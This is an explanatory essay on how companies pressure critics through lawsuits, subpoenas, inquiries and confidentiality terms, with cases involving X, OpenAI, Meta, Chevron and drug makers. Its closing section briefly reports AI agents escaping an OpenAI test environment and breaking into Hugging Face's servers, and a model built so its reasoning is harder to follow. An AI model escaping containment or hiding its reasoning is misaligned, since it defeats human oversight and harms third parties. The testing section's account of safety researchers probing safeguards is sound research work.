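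In an appeal brief quoted in MLex's *X Corp. moves to revive data-scraping case* (2024), X accused Breyer of turning "vanilla" contract claims into a defamation claim it never made. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard argument on 30 September 2026 and has yet to rule, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate*. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reported that one judge questioned the contract damages and another doubted that anyone could be liable for publishing true information. Judges' questions are only a rough guide to how they will rule. CCDH won in the lower court but has been defending the case for more than three years.

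### Media Matters and the choice of court

X's dispute with Media Matters, an American media watchdog, is harder to assess because X does allege that the group's reporting was false. In November 2023 Media Matters reported that adverts for Apple, IBM and other brands had appeared beside pro-Nazi posts. Musk promised a "thermonuclear lawsuit". X sued in Texas within days, its Irish subsidiary sued in Dublin in December, and its Singapore subsidiary sued in Singapore in July 2024 for $26 million.

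X objects to Media Matters' method. The Online Citizen's *Singapore High Court stays X subsidiary's defamation suit against Media Matters* (2026) gives the subsidiary's version of events, which Media Matters did not dispute before the judge. In that version, Media Matters staff used an account that followed only 30 users, all either extremists or major advertisers, while a typical active user follows 219. They refreshed the feed until it showed 13 to 15 times as many adverts per hour as an average user would see.

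A test like this can show that X's systems will place an advert beside a pro-Nazi post, but not how often that happens to ordinary users. The Singapore judge, Low Siew Ling, thought the article had given readers the impression that it described an average user's experience. She found an arguable case that its statements were false and malicious, but did not find that they were. X therefore has a stronger complaint here than it had against CCDH.

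The complaint does not explain why X needed three courts. MediaPost's *Media Matters Must Face Musk Suit In Ireland, Court Rules* notes that X's own terms sent disputes to San Francisco. However, the Ninth Circuit held in December 2025 that Media Matters had waited too long to rely on those terms. Low halted the Singapore case in June 2026 because it overlapped with the one in Texas, where the trial is due to start on 29 March 2027. She added that flying witnesses to Singapore would particularly strain a non-profit. Filing several suits over one article is one of the usual signs of a SLAPP, but a claimant with a sound case can also do this.

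Media Matters said it had already spent millions of dollars on the fight (Bloomberg Law, *X Can Proceed With International Lawsuits Against Media Matters*, 2025). CCDH won before discovery began, but discovery in the Texas case has produced more than 400,000 documents. In April 2026 the Texas judge ordered Media Matters to give X its employee lists and information about its editorial process (Brewer, *Judge Orders Media Matters To Give X Its Employee Lists*, 2026). X has obtained information about its critic that it could not have got by closing an account, whatever the jury decides.

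X has also struggled to show who caused its losses. It sued a group of advertisers for allegedly organising a boycott, and a judge dismissed the case in March 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *Musk's X Loses Suit Claiming Advertiser Boycott of Platform*, 2026). If advertisers left partly because of Musk's own statements, X would have to separate those losses from any that Media Matters caused.

### Measuring research that did not happen

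Surveys are the main evidence that such cases deter other researchers. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research ran the best-known one at Reuters' request in September 2023, two months after X sued CCDH. It asked academics and civil society researchers about their planned studies of X. The Coalition emailed its own members and several academic lists, and 167 people replied.

Respondents reported 30 cancelled projects, 47 stalled ones and 27 that had moved to another platform, a total of 104 affected studies. By coincidence, 104 of the 167 respondents (62%) said they were concerned about legal action over their findings or use of data. Reuters' *Elon Musk's X restructuring curtails disinformation research, spurs legal fears* gives both figures but reports that most respondents attributed their cancelled or paused work to changes to X's API. X had ended free academic access and was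 charging $100 to $42,000 a month.

Later accounts have not clearly separated the effects of legal risk from those of X's higher prices. Tech Policy Press' *The future of platform research depends on collective action* describes the affected studies as if fear of being sued were the main reason they were disrupted. Some researchers did give legal risk as a reason. One, who was studying how people on X discuss rape, moved to another platform because of it, but also doubted the scientific validity of data collected without the API. A survey that covers legal risk and prices together cannot show how many projects would have survived if X had raised its prices but sued nobody.

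The sample is another weakness. Members of a group that defends the right to study technology are probably more worried about lawsuits than other researchers, and people with a cancelled project had more reason to reply. The study also had no comparison group. A better study would compare projects that needed the API with projects that used other data, before and after July 2023. If the number of projects using other data also fell after the lawsuit, the API's price could not explain that drop.

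Doe and Whittaker (2026) surveyed security researchers and journalists between December 2025 and January 2026 for *Under Pressure*. They received over 100 replies, according to Whittaker's newsletter, This Week in Security. Three-quarters of respondents had received some kind of threat, including from criminals, and half had received at least one legal threat. Researchers were as likely as journalists to have received one.

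Doe and Whittaker recruited respondents through their own sites and social media, and they warn that the sample is not random. The results could overstate how common threats are, because people with a threat to report may have been keener to answer. They could also understate it, because anyone who had left the field after a threat was less likely to see the survey. The share who were threatened does not measure lost research, since some of them may have carried on as before.

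The Coalition surveyed technology researchers again for a 2025 report. Nearly 70% reported threats to their safety or security, according to *New CITR report on The State of Independent Technology Research*. CAAD's *Independent tech researchers are under pressure* counts nearly 500 researchers in 45 countries, but that figure includes interviews and case studies as well as surveys, so it is unclear how many people the 70% is based on. The threats came from political actors as well as the technology industry, so the 70% does not measure pressure from companies alone.

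### Testing AI systems

People who test AI models depend on accounts even more than people who study social media do. Posts on X are often public, but a chatbot's answers usually appear only to the user who asked. A developer can end the research by closing the account. Models with downloadable weights (the numerical values that determine a model's behaviour) are an exception, because researchers can run these models on their own machines.

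Longpre and colleagues examined the rules of seven developers in early 2024. The terms for popular systems, including those of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Midjourney, prohibited much of what safety testers do, such as bypassing a model's safeguards or making it produce hate speech. The companies say these rules deter misuse, which is a fair reason because a request for instructions to build a weapon looks the same whether it comes from a tester or a criminal. Deterring misuse is a weaker reason for denying an explanation or appeal to testers who have identified themselves.

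Account suspensions are the best-documented reprisal. Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions by OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney during public-interest research, but withheld most details to protect the people involved. In the case they describe, the artist Reid Southen and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus found that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended the account used for the research without warning or explanation. The lost subscriptions soon cost hundreds of dollars, and bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open a new account.

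Southen co-wrote the paper, so this is partly a first-hand account by an interested party. Without an explanation from Midjourney, it is unclear whether the company was punishing the findings or enforcing a rule against the prompts. In unusually blunt terms of service, Midjourney warned users whose knowing infringement costs it money that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". Someone who deliberately asks for a copyrighted character to test whether the system will produce it might reasonably worry about that warning.

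Lawsuits over AI testing, by contrast, are mainly a fear. The nearest example in the paper is OpenAI's argument, after the New York Times sued it over copyright, that the newspaper's testing of its model amounted to hacking. The evidence of a chilling effect comes from informal conversations among the paper's authors and their colleagues, who describe researchers choosing milder tests or sharing results only with close contacts. The paper acknowledges that this leaves out people who were too worried to do the research at all. It also found that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely, and OpenAI extended its safe harbour to some model safety research after reading a draft.

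The uncertainty has outlasted those terms. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) warns that researchers who build fake personas, infer people's emotions or work on security may have to avoid certain models, and that a change in the terms can force a project to change direction. *Testing the Black Box* (2026) describes similar obstacles to testing health chatbots, where bot detection and request limits hinder large-scale tests through the ordinary website. Researchers can often use an API instead, but it may lack the chatbot's memory of the user or its safety filters. A tester who follows the rules may therefore get accurate results about a version of the product that patients never use.

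## Subpoenas and official inquiries into critics

X could demand Media Matters' employee lists because it had sued Media Matters. A company in a lawsuit with someone else can also demand records from critics it has not sued. Those critics then face legal bills in a case where they have nothing to win.

### How a non-party subpoena works

In an American federal case, a lawyer for either side can write and sign a subpoena without asking a judge. The lawyer notifies the other side and has someone deliver the subpoena.

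A recipient who objects to handing over documents must usually say so in writing within 14 days, and then does not have to produce the disputed material unless a judge orders it. The sender can negotiate, ask a judge to enforce the subpoena or let the matter drop. The recipient can also go to court first and ask a judge to quash (cancel) or narrow the subpoena. The judge must do one or the other if the subpoena demands privileged material or imposes an undue burden. Anyone who ignores a subpoena risks being held in contempt of court.

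Subpoena recipients pay for their own lawyers and searches, at least at first. A judge who orders production over an objection must protect the recipient from significant expense, and can penalise the lawyer who issued the subpoena for not taking reasonable steps to avoid an undue burden. But getting a judge to apply either rule also costs the recipient money.

Three questions help to separate fact-finding from harassment: are the documents relevant to a claim or defence, is the request broader than necessary, and could the sender have got the information from a less intrusive source? The federal rules require judges to consider all three. The Ninth Circuit, whose territory includes California, applies a stricter test to the internal messages of political campaigns. In a 2010 case over California's ban on same-sex marriage, it held that such messages must be highly relevant and unavailable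 elsewhere, and that the request must be carefully tailored.

A subpoena that fails this test put a burden on its recipient that the lawsuit didn't require. The failure doesn't prove a bad motive, because the lawyer may have been careless.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI, left its board in 2018 and started a competitor, xAI, in 2023. He sued OpenAI in a California state court in February 2024, withdrew that case in June and filed a new one in federal court two months later. Among other things, he wanted to stop OpenAI from restructuring its for-profit arm, which a nonprofit controlled.

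In counterclaims filed in April 2025, OpenAI (2025) accused Musk of a harassment campaign that included press attacks, baseless legal claims and a "sham bid" of $97.4 billion for its assets. It alleged that an investor behind the bid had suggested on television that its aim was to get "behind the wall" at OpenAI. That August, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers denied Musk's request to dismiss the counterclaims, The American Bazaar reported.

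By then, OpenAI was sending subpoenas to groups that had criticised its restructuring. At least seven nonprofits said they had received one: the Midas Project, Encode, Ekō, the Future of Life Institute, the San Francisco Foundation, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI). Some of their staff also received personal subpoenas. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a policy group with three employees, was sitting down to dinner with his wife when a sheriff's deputy came to serve him.

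The widely reported visit is weak evidence of intimidation. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that the company's law firm had used its standard vendor, that deputies often work part-time as process servers and that someone had phoned Calvin beforehand to arrange a time. Musk's side went to greater lengths in the same lawsuit. Its process servers and investigators tried 11 times to hand a subpoena to a former interim chief executive of OpenAI, according to *Musk Accuses OpenAI Ex-Exec Of Subpoena 'Cat And Mouse'* (Eslinger, 2025).

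The nine requests to Encode are more revealing. Kwon published them, and *OpenAI #15*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, transcribes them. The table groups them by subject and applies the three questions to each. SB 53 is a California AI transparency bill that Encode had helped draft and that legislators were still debating when the subpoena arrived.

| What OpenAI requested | Relevance to the Musk case | Breadth | Less intrusive source |
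|---|---|---|---|
| Musk's part in founding Encode, and any money from him | Direct, if he was using critics against OpenAI | Narrow | Musk, already a party |
| Contacts with Musk, Meta, Mark Zuckerberg or the Future of Life Institute about OpenAI | Direct for Musk, weaker for the others | Fairly wide | Musk, for his own messages |
| Musk's part in an open letter to OpenAI | Direct | Fairly narrow | Musk |
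| Any bid for OpenAI or its assets | Direct for Musk's bid | Wide | Musk and the other bidders |
| All of Encode's funders, with amounts and dates | Weak, unless a donor was a front for Musk | Every donor | A sworn answer about Musk's money |
| All documents about OpenAI's governance or structure | Weak | Nearly all of Encode's work on the subject | OpenAI's own files, for the facts |
| All documents about SB 53 | None, apart from any role Musk played | Very wide | The same request, limited to Musk |

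The subpoena to Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project also demanded a full list of funders and everything about OpenAI's governance, though it did not mention SB 53. Johnston said this amounted to asking for a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public that the group had spoken to about the restructuring. Full compliance would have revealed the group's contacts, although OpenAI did not explicitly ask for a list of journalists, contrary to what some accounts imply.

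OpenAI's best case for the subpoenas rests on its counterclaims. If Musk had secretly paid nonprofits to attack the company, the payments would have been evidence of the harassment it alleged. Musk would have had good reason to hide them, so OpenAI could not just take his word. Some links were worth checking. Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015, and Encode had filed a brief supporting some of his arguments against the restructuring. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* quotes Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, as saying the groups "duck, dodge, bob, and weave" on who funds them. Kwon added that requests for "all" documents are standard and that the lawyers on each side then negotiate them down.

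This justifies the requests about Musk but does little to justify those in the last three rows of the table. Michael Page, a former litigator who had worked at OpenAI and later campaigned with several of the groups, accepted that OpenAI could seek evidence of Musk's alleged harassment if its requests were narrow and well founded. Page pointed out that Encode's brief had disclosed its funding, and that Ekō, the Midas Project and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had filed no brief. The recipients shared a record of campaigning against the restructuring.

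Kwon said the company subpoenaed groups outside the lawsuit because they, too, had backed Musk's opposition to the restructuring, which raised questions about their funding. By that reasoning, criticising the company was enough to make a group a suspect. Many people who wanted nothing to do with Musk also opposed the restructuring, and Page noted that all the groups he discussed had publicly criticised Musk.

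Some of OpenAI's other grounds for suspicion were weak. It suspected that CANI was connected to Musk partly because the group's chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. The elderly couple behind the company said they had named it after what the street used to be called. OpenAI also filed a complaint with California's political ethics regulator, accusing CANI of breaking lobbying laws, according to KCMO Talk Radio's *OpenAI Accuses Nonprofit of Violating Lobbying Laws, Ties to Musk*.

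OpenAI also had less intrusive sources available. The San Francisco Foundation said it had told OpenAI's representatives months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk. OpenAI didn't have to believe this, but it could have asked for a short sworn statement. Johnston would have willingly answered a question about Musk's money, and noted that public tax filings showed the Midas Project's income for the previous year was below $75,000.

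Meta raised the same objection when OpenAI subpoenaed it over Musk's bid. It told the court that OpenAI should get the records from those who had joined the bid, Fortune (2025) reported. Musk's lawyers said that he and xAI had already handed over their bid documents, according to The Star's *Musk's lawyers try to stop OpenAI obtaining bid documents from Meta* (2025). Meta can afford to argue this in court, but Encode could answer its subpoena only because lawyers worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the groups' legal fees.

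The recipients kept speaking out, but the subpoenas burdened them in ways beyond legal work and the Midas Project's trouble with insurers. Calvin called the episode the most stressful period of his professional life. He waited until the governor had signed SB 53 to speak publicly about the request concerning the bill, because he didn't want to distract from it. The Chronicle of Philanthropy lists the subpoenas among several things about OpenAI's nonprofit arm that unsettled other nonprofit leaders, which suggests some wider effect but doesn't show how large it was.

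Joshua Achiam, the OpenAI employee who publicly criticised the subpoenas, agreed that Musk was "out to get us". He argued that OpenAI had plenty of public material to use against Musk and should not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one".

No judge seems to have decided whether the requests to Encode were proper. Calvin's lawyers objected in writing, and Calvin said OpenAI never replied. Kwon said that the lawyers' exchanges were civil, that Encode had denied having some of the material and refused to provide the rest, and that "Discovery is now closed, and that's that." In a dispute about Musk's bid, the magistrate judge handling discovery criticised the scope of what OpenAI was seeking, though thezvi treats this as a rebuke over the nonprofits. In late August the judge postponed discovery into the bid and Meta's role in it, according to *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's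 Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025). That ruling undercut the requests to Encode about the bid, at least temporarily, but did not address those about donors or SB 53.

In May 2026 a jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims. Fortune (2026) reported that his lawyer reserved the right to appeal. The nonprofits' donor lists could not have affected the jury's finding, though OpenAI could not have known the previous August that the case would be decided on timing.

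The broad requests probably count as intimidation even if nobody at OpenAI meant to frighten anyone. They placed a real burden on the recipients, whom OpenAI chose because of their stance on the restructuring, and OpenAI could easily have foreseen that small groups would become more cautious. The journalist Timothy Lee suggested that OpenAI may have hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. That is a plausible explanation of how the requests came to be written, but Kwon later defended them.

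### Chevron, tobacco and drug companies

Older cases show how judges treat such demands when asked to rule on them. In 2011 a court in Ecuador ordered Chevron to pay billions of dollars for oil pollution in the Amazon. Chevron said that Steven Donziger and other lawyers for local residents had obtained the judgment by fraud, and a federal judge in New York agreed in 2014. To build its case, Chevron had sought records from many people connected to the Ecuadorian lawsuit.

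Chevron sought some 600 hours of unused footage from Joe Berlinger, who had directed *Crude*, a documentary about the company's legal dispute with Ecuadorian residents. In 2010 a judge ordered him to hand over all of it, but an appeals court narrowed the order to scenes involving the residents' lawyers, experts and Ecuadorian officials. The appeals court later explained that a journalist's right to protect unpublished material depends on independence, which Berlinger had not shown, because Steven Donziger, a lawyer for the residents, had asked for a film told from their side. The footage showed the residents' lawyers meeting an expert who was supposed to be neutral, which the court would not have seen if a rule had protected every critic's files.

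Chevron was less successful against Amazon Watch, a California group that had campaigned alongside the residents. In 2013 a federal magistrate judge in San Francisco quashed Chevron's subpoena to the group on First Amendment grounds. The judge found that Chevron had not shown the campaign was anything other than protected speech, and that its requests were too broad. This is the closest precedent for the OpenAI subpoenas, because it comes from the same federal district and in both cases a company wanted a campaign group's files for use against someone else. Encode and the Midas Project would have had a good chance of defeating the broad requests if OpenAI had tried to enforce them.

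Tobacco companies sought data from scientists whose findings could be used against them in court. Irving Selikoff of Mount Sinai hospital in New York had studied lung cancer among asbestos workers who smoked. A state judge blocked the companies' subpoenas for Selikoff's data in 1987. Two years later, a federal appeals court upheld subpoenas for much the same data in other lawsuits, but let the researchers remove details that identified participants. The companies had a fair point, because experts testifying against them relied on Selikoff's work, which the companies could not check without the data.

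R.J. Reynolds made a less defensible demand of Paul Fischer, a doctor at the Medical College of Georgia. Fischer's 1991 study found that six-year-olds recognised the cartoon camel from the company's cigarette advertising about as well as they recognised Mickey Mouse. Reynolds subpoenaed his records, including the children's names and telephone numbers. After Fischer resisted the subpoena, the company used Georgia's public records law to get the data from the college, without the names. Critics who work at public universities can face public records requests even after a judge has protected them from a subpoena.

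While defending lawsuits over its painkillers Celebrex and Bextra, Pfizer subpoenaed the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *JAMA* and a sister journal for confidential peer reviews of papers on the drugs. In 2008, federal judges in Illinois and Massachusetts refused to enforce the demands for the reviews. They thought the unpublished comments would add little to the published science, and that reviewers would be less candid if companies could read what they wrote.

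The rulings follow the three questions fairly closely. Judges enforced subpoenas for evidence central to the case, often after removing names or narrowing the request, and blocked subpoenas that sought a critic's contacts or opinions. This pattern should reassure critics who can afford to litigate until a judge rules.

### Congress, regulators and visas

Officials can make similar demands without a lawsuit. In 2023 the House Judiciary Committee, chaired by Republican Jim Jordan, subpoenaed Stanford University over its Internet Observatory, which studied false rumours about elections and vaccines. The committee suspected researchers of helping the government pressure platforms into removing lawful speech. That August it subpoenaed CCDH, a month after X sued the group. Critics have less protection against a congressional subpoena than in a private case, because the Supreme Court held in 1975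 that judges generally cannot block one issued for a legitimate legislative purpose.

By mid-2024 the Stanford Internet Observatory had lost its founding director and most of its staff. Former staff and outside researchers blamed political pressure and legal costs. Stanford denied that it was closing the Observatory and said its founding grants were running out. Both explanations may be true, since a university has less reason to find new funding for work that keeps drawing subpoenas.

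X was connected to these inquiries but did not control them. In late 2022 Musk gave selected journalists access to internal Twitter documents, which Jordan's investigation later used, and in 2024 X cited the committee's findings when it sued advertisers. But the committee had its own political reasons to act, and it also subpoenaed Meta, Google's parent company and other technology firms. The public record does not show that X asked for the subpoenas.

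State officials were the first to investigate Media Matters. Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton announced an investigation in November 2023, on the day X sued the group. Shortly before, Stephen Miller, a former aide to Donald Trump, had suggested on X that conservative attorneys general look into Media Matters, and Musk had replied "Interesting". The link between the company and the inquiry is closer here than in the Stanford case, but Musk's reply was not a request for an investigation. A federal judge blocked Paxton's demand for documents, and an appeals court upheld the decision in May 2025.

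That same month the Federal Trade Commission also sent Media Matters a demand, as part of an inquiry into whether groups had colluded to organise advertising boycotts. The demand covered communications with other watchdogs and documents from the litigation with X. The commission routinely investigates collusion among competitors, but Media Matters does not compete with X or advertise on it. In August 2025 Judge Sparkle Sooknanan blocked the demand, finding that it was probably retaliation for protected speech. Media Matters had told the court it was withholding some of its reporting because of the inquiry, which is more direct evidence of a chilling effect than most surveys provide. In October 2025 an appeals court refused to suspend the order while the commission appealed.

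The commission's demand clearly overlapped with X's interests. The commission wanted papers from X's own lawsuit, its theory resembled the one X was using against advertisers, and Musk was working for the Trump administration when it sent the demand. No public document shows that Musk or X asked for the demand, so the company's role is best rated "unknown".

In December 2025 the State Department barred five Europeans from entering the United States, accusing them of leading efforts to coerce American platforms into censorship. They were Imran Ahmed, the head of CCDH; Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index, which rates news sites for advertisers; Anna-Lena von Hodenberg and Josephine Ballon of HateAid, a German group that supports victims of online abuse; and Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who championed the EU's law on platforms. The European Commission had fined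 X €120 million under that law less than three weeks earlier. The bans served the interests of platforms that object to European regulation, but the administration had its own reasons for opposing such rules, and there is no public evidence that a company chose the names.

The consequences were most serious for Ahmed, a British citizen with permanent residence in the United States and an American wife and child. He sued, and on 25 December a federal judge in New York temporarily barred the government from detaining or deporting him. X could win nothing from CCDH without persuading a judge, which it failed to do in 2024, but the State Department imposed its bans before any judge had reviewed them.

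## Confidentiality terms, dismissal and pressure through employers

A company does not need a judge or an official to pressure people who work for it or depend on its money. It can hold them to a contract they signed before they had anything to criticise, stop funding their research, or dismiss them. If they work for someone else, it can complain to their employer.

### Four instruments and their ordinary uses

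A confidentiality duty can keep an engineer from taking a battery maker's recipe to a rival, or hospital staff from leaking patients' records. It restricts what people reveal but leaves them free to give an opinion. It silences people when it stops them from warning those a product may hurt, or when it covers so much information that a critic can't explain a criticism without breaching it.

A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism of the company, even if it is true and based on public information. Both sides of a dispute may reasonably want one. In a settlement, for example, the company may pay an employee who alleges unfair treatment to end the dispute, and each agrees not to criticize the other. Such an agreement is much harder to defend if it binds only the employee, lasts for life, or offers the employee only what they have already earned.

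Companies that pay for research often reserve the right to read a paper before the researchers submit it. A delay of a month or two lets the sponsor apply for a patent, remove trade secrets and point out mistakes. A right to refuse publication is more dangerous because the sponsor can release only the favourable results.

Employers have similar control over their own researchers. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* describes how economist Tom Cunningham left the company. OpenAI denied suppressing research and said it had expanded its economic work. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told staff that a company that puts AI into the world is expected to "take agency for the outcomes". That is a fair reason to ask researchers for remedies as well as problems, but it doesn't settle what happens to a finding that has no remedy.

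Employers can enforce all these duties through dismissal. A complaint to a critic's employer can expose misconduct, such as invented data. It starts to look like intimidation when a company goes to the critic's boss instead of answering the finding, or keeps complaining after an investigation has cleared the critic. GlaxoSmithKline pressured the diabetes researcher John Buse partly through the head of his department.

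### Olivieri and Apotex

Nancy Olivieri, a blood specialist at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto and a professor at the University of Toronto, treated people with thalassaemia, an inherited anaemia. Her patients needed regular transfusions, which gradually deposit iron in the heart and liver. In the 1990s, they took the standard drug for removing iron through a needle under the skin, for many hours at a time. An alternative drug, deferiprone, was a pill, so it could make their lives much easier.

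In 1993 Olivieri and a colleague, Gideon Koren, signed a contract with the Canadian drug company Apotex for a trial comparing the two drugs. The contract required them to keep everything they learned secret during the trial and for a year afterwards unless Apotex agreed to its release. The main exception allowed disclosure to regulators deciding whether to approve the drug. A 1995 contract for a second study, which followed patients already taking deferiprone, had no such secrecy requirement.

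By early 1996 Olivieri believed that deferiprone was losing its effect in some patients. Apotex disagreed with her reading of the data. She took her concern to the hospital's research ethics board, which told her to inform the patients and revise their consent forms. On 24 May 1996 Apotex ended both Toronto studies. It warned her of legal action if she disclosed her conclusions without its consent, but she told the patients anyway.

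The next year, Olivieri identified what she thought was a more serious risk, scarring of the liver. In August 1998 she and her colleagues published a small study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in which scarring had worsened in 5 of 14 patients on deferiprone and in none of 12 on the older drug. Apotex disputed the finding, and a larger study in 2002 found no such progression. European regulators approved deferiprone in 1999, and American regulators approved it in 2011 for patients whom existing treatments did not help enough.

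Olivieri had a duty to warn her patients whether or not she was right about the drug, because patients deciding whether to stay in a trial need to know if the doctor running it thinks the treatment may be failing. Apotex could have told the patients why it disagreed.

Olivieri's employers had a financial reason not to antagonise Apotex. The university was negotiating a donation of about C$20 million from the company, and its affiliated hospitals hoped for roughly C$10 million more. In 1999 the university's president, Robert Prichard, wrote to Canada's prime minister to oppose changes to drug patent rules that threatened Apotex's revenue and therefore the gift. He later apologised. His letter doesn't prove that anyone withheld help from Olivieri to protect the donation, but it shows that the university was willing to lobby for a prospective donor.

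The hospital commissioned a review, which in 1998 criticised Olivieri for not reporting the liver risk to the ethics board. In January 1999 the hospital removed her as head of its programme for inherited blood disorders, then restored much of her authority within weeks, after specialists from abroad intervened. Koren had been sending anonymous letters attacking Olivieri and her supporters, which he denied until DNA evidence identified him. No public evidence shows that Apotex asked him to write them.

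In 2001 an inquiry commissioned by the Canadian Association of University Teachers concluded that Apotex's threats were improper and that neither the hospital nor the university had supported Olivieri effectively. The association campaigns for academic freedom, which may be a reason to discount its inquiry somewhat, but Ontario's medical regulator, which had no such mission, also dismissed the complaints against her that year. Her legal fight with Apotex lasted until 2014.

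### Dong and Boots

In the late 1980s, Flint Laboratories agreed to pay about $250,000 for a study comparing Synthroid, its thyroid hormone pill, with three competitors. Betty Dong, a clinical pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, ran the study. Synthroid dominated the American market, and Flint hoped and expected to show that cheaper versions were inferior. The contract barred anyone from publishing or releasing the data without Flint's written consent. The university's policy did not allow such a restriction, but the clause stayed in. Boots, a British company, then took over Flint.

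Dong gave 22 women each of the four products in turn, for six weeks at a time, and measured the hormone in their blood. By the end of 1990 she had found that the products were bioequivalent, meaning they delivered the hormone similarly enough for regulators to treat them as interchangeable. Her team later estimated that switching to the cheaper versions would save Americans $356 million a year.

Boots spent the next four years attacking the study. It complained to the university's chancellor and several department heads about how the research was done. The university investigated and found only minor problems. Boots may have had a scientific point, because endocrinologists have since questioned whether the standard test of the time could detect small but important differences between thyroid pills. It could have raised this in a reply to the published paper.

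*JAMA* accepted the paper and scheduled it for publication on 25 January 1995, but Dong withdrew it less than two weeks before then. Boots had threatened to sue over the consent clause, and the university's lawyers had told the researchers that they would have to defend themselves without the university's help. Boots employees then published their own analysis of Dong's data, which reached the opposite conclusion, in a journal that one of them helped to edit.

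BASF, a German company, bought Boots' drug business soon afterwards. The *Wall Street Journal* exposed the affair in April 1996, the American drug regulator put pressure on BASF, and *JAMA* published the study in April 1997. At $356 million a year, the 27-month delay would have cost patients and insurers at most about $800 million, assuming that every patient would have switched as soon as the paper appeared. BASF later paid more than $100 million to settle claims from patients and insurers.

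The University of California was not expecting a gift from Boots comparable to the one the University of Toronto expected from Apotex. It cleared Dong of serious error but still left her to face the lawsuit alone, probably because withdrawing the paper was cheaper than defending it. A researcher can therefore lose an employer's support even when the employer agrees with the findings. Boots had a stronger contractual argument than Apotex because its clause had no end date. The case for urgent disclosure was also weaker, since Dong's finding would have saved money, whereas Olivieri was warning people about a drug they were taking.

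### Leaving OpenAI and Meta

Technology companies have used similar terms when staff leave. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the terms of OpenAI's exit agreement. According to a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, it forbade former employees from ever criticising the company or acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. For many people that stake was probably worth millions of dollars.

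Departing staff had sixty days to sign, according to *Recent OpenAI departures*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. OpenAI could also exclude former employees from the annual events at which they could sell their stakes, so signing did not guarantee that they would get the money, and they had reason to stay on good terms with the company indefinitely. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance, refused to sign and said the equity he expected to lose was about 85% of his family's net worth.

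OpenAI withdrew the terms within days of the report and released most former employees from the non-disparagement clause. It said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. But the threat could work without being carried out, because OpenAI had no reason to take equity from people who kept quiet. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said he had not known about the provision. Piper then reported that Altman had signed company documents that allowed OpenAI to take equity back, though executives do sign papers they have not read closely.

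That July, whistleblowers said they had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, about OpenAI severance and nondisclosure terms that they considered illegally restrictive. Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove its not silencing staff* (2024) also reports that Senator Charles Grassley pressed the company on the terms. The complaint concerned reports to the authorities, which a company has much less reason to restrict than public criticism.

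Meta has enforced a severance agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook who published *Careless People*, a memoir of her time there, in March 2025. The agreement included a non-disparagement clause and required disputes to go to private arbitration instead of court. Meta dismissed her in 2017 and says it did so for poor performance and "toxic behavior". She says the dismissal was retaliation for accusing her boss of sexual harassment. Meta says it investigated that accusation and found it baseless.

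Meta asked for an emergency ruling, and the day after the book came out an arbitrator ordered Wynn-Williams to stop promoting it and to stop criticizing the company. She did not take part in the hearing. The arbitrator did not rule on whether the book was accurate. The book's publisher had signed no agreement with Meta and kept selling it, and American readers bought about 60,000 copies in the first week.

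In April 2025 Wynn-Williams told a Senate subcommittee that Meta had helped China develop censorship tools. Meta called her testimony "divorced from reality". That September, the British MP Louise Haigh told Parliament that Wynn-Williams faced a penalty of $50,000 for each breach and was close to bankruptcy. She had reportedly not yet had to pay any penalties. The order was still in force then, and no final ruling on the agreement was public.

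Meta's best argument is that Wynn-Williams accepted severance pay in return for a promise and could have refused. This is stronger than OpenAI's position in 2024, because severance is usually money the employee would not otherwise receive. But the arrangement leaves readers worse informed, because Meta can dispute her book in public while she risks $50,000 for answering.

### OpenAI's dismissals in 2026

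OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in the autumn of 2026. This case is harder to judge because OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information, and nearly all the evidence is private.

In July, OpenAI revealed that AI agents had escaped from one of its test environments and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak was METR's technical contact, that Balesni also worked on OpenAI's investigation, and that Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (Hindustan Times, 2026) adds that the three had been fighting to keep the workings of AI systems visible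 and to let outsiders examine them.

On 1 September *The Information* published an article about Astra, a new OpenAI model whose design reportedly made its reasoning harder for people to follow. OpenAI suspected a leak. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (Free Press Journal, 2026), summarising the *Wall Street Journal*, says the security team called three safety researchers into meetings that month and asked them to unlock their personal phones, then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI suspected them of giving details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) says the chats had disappearing messages turned on.

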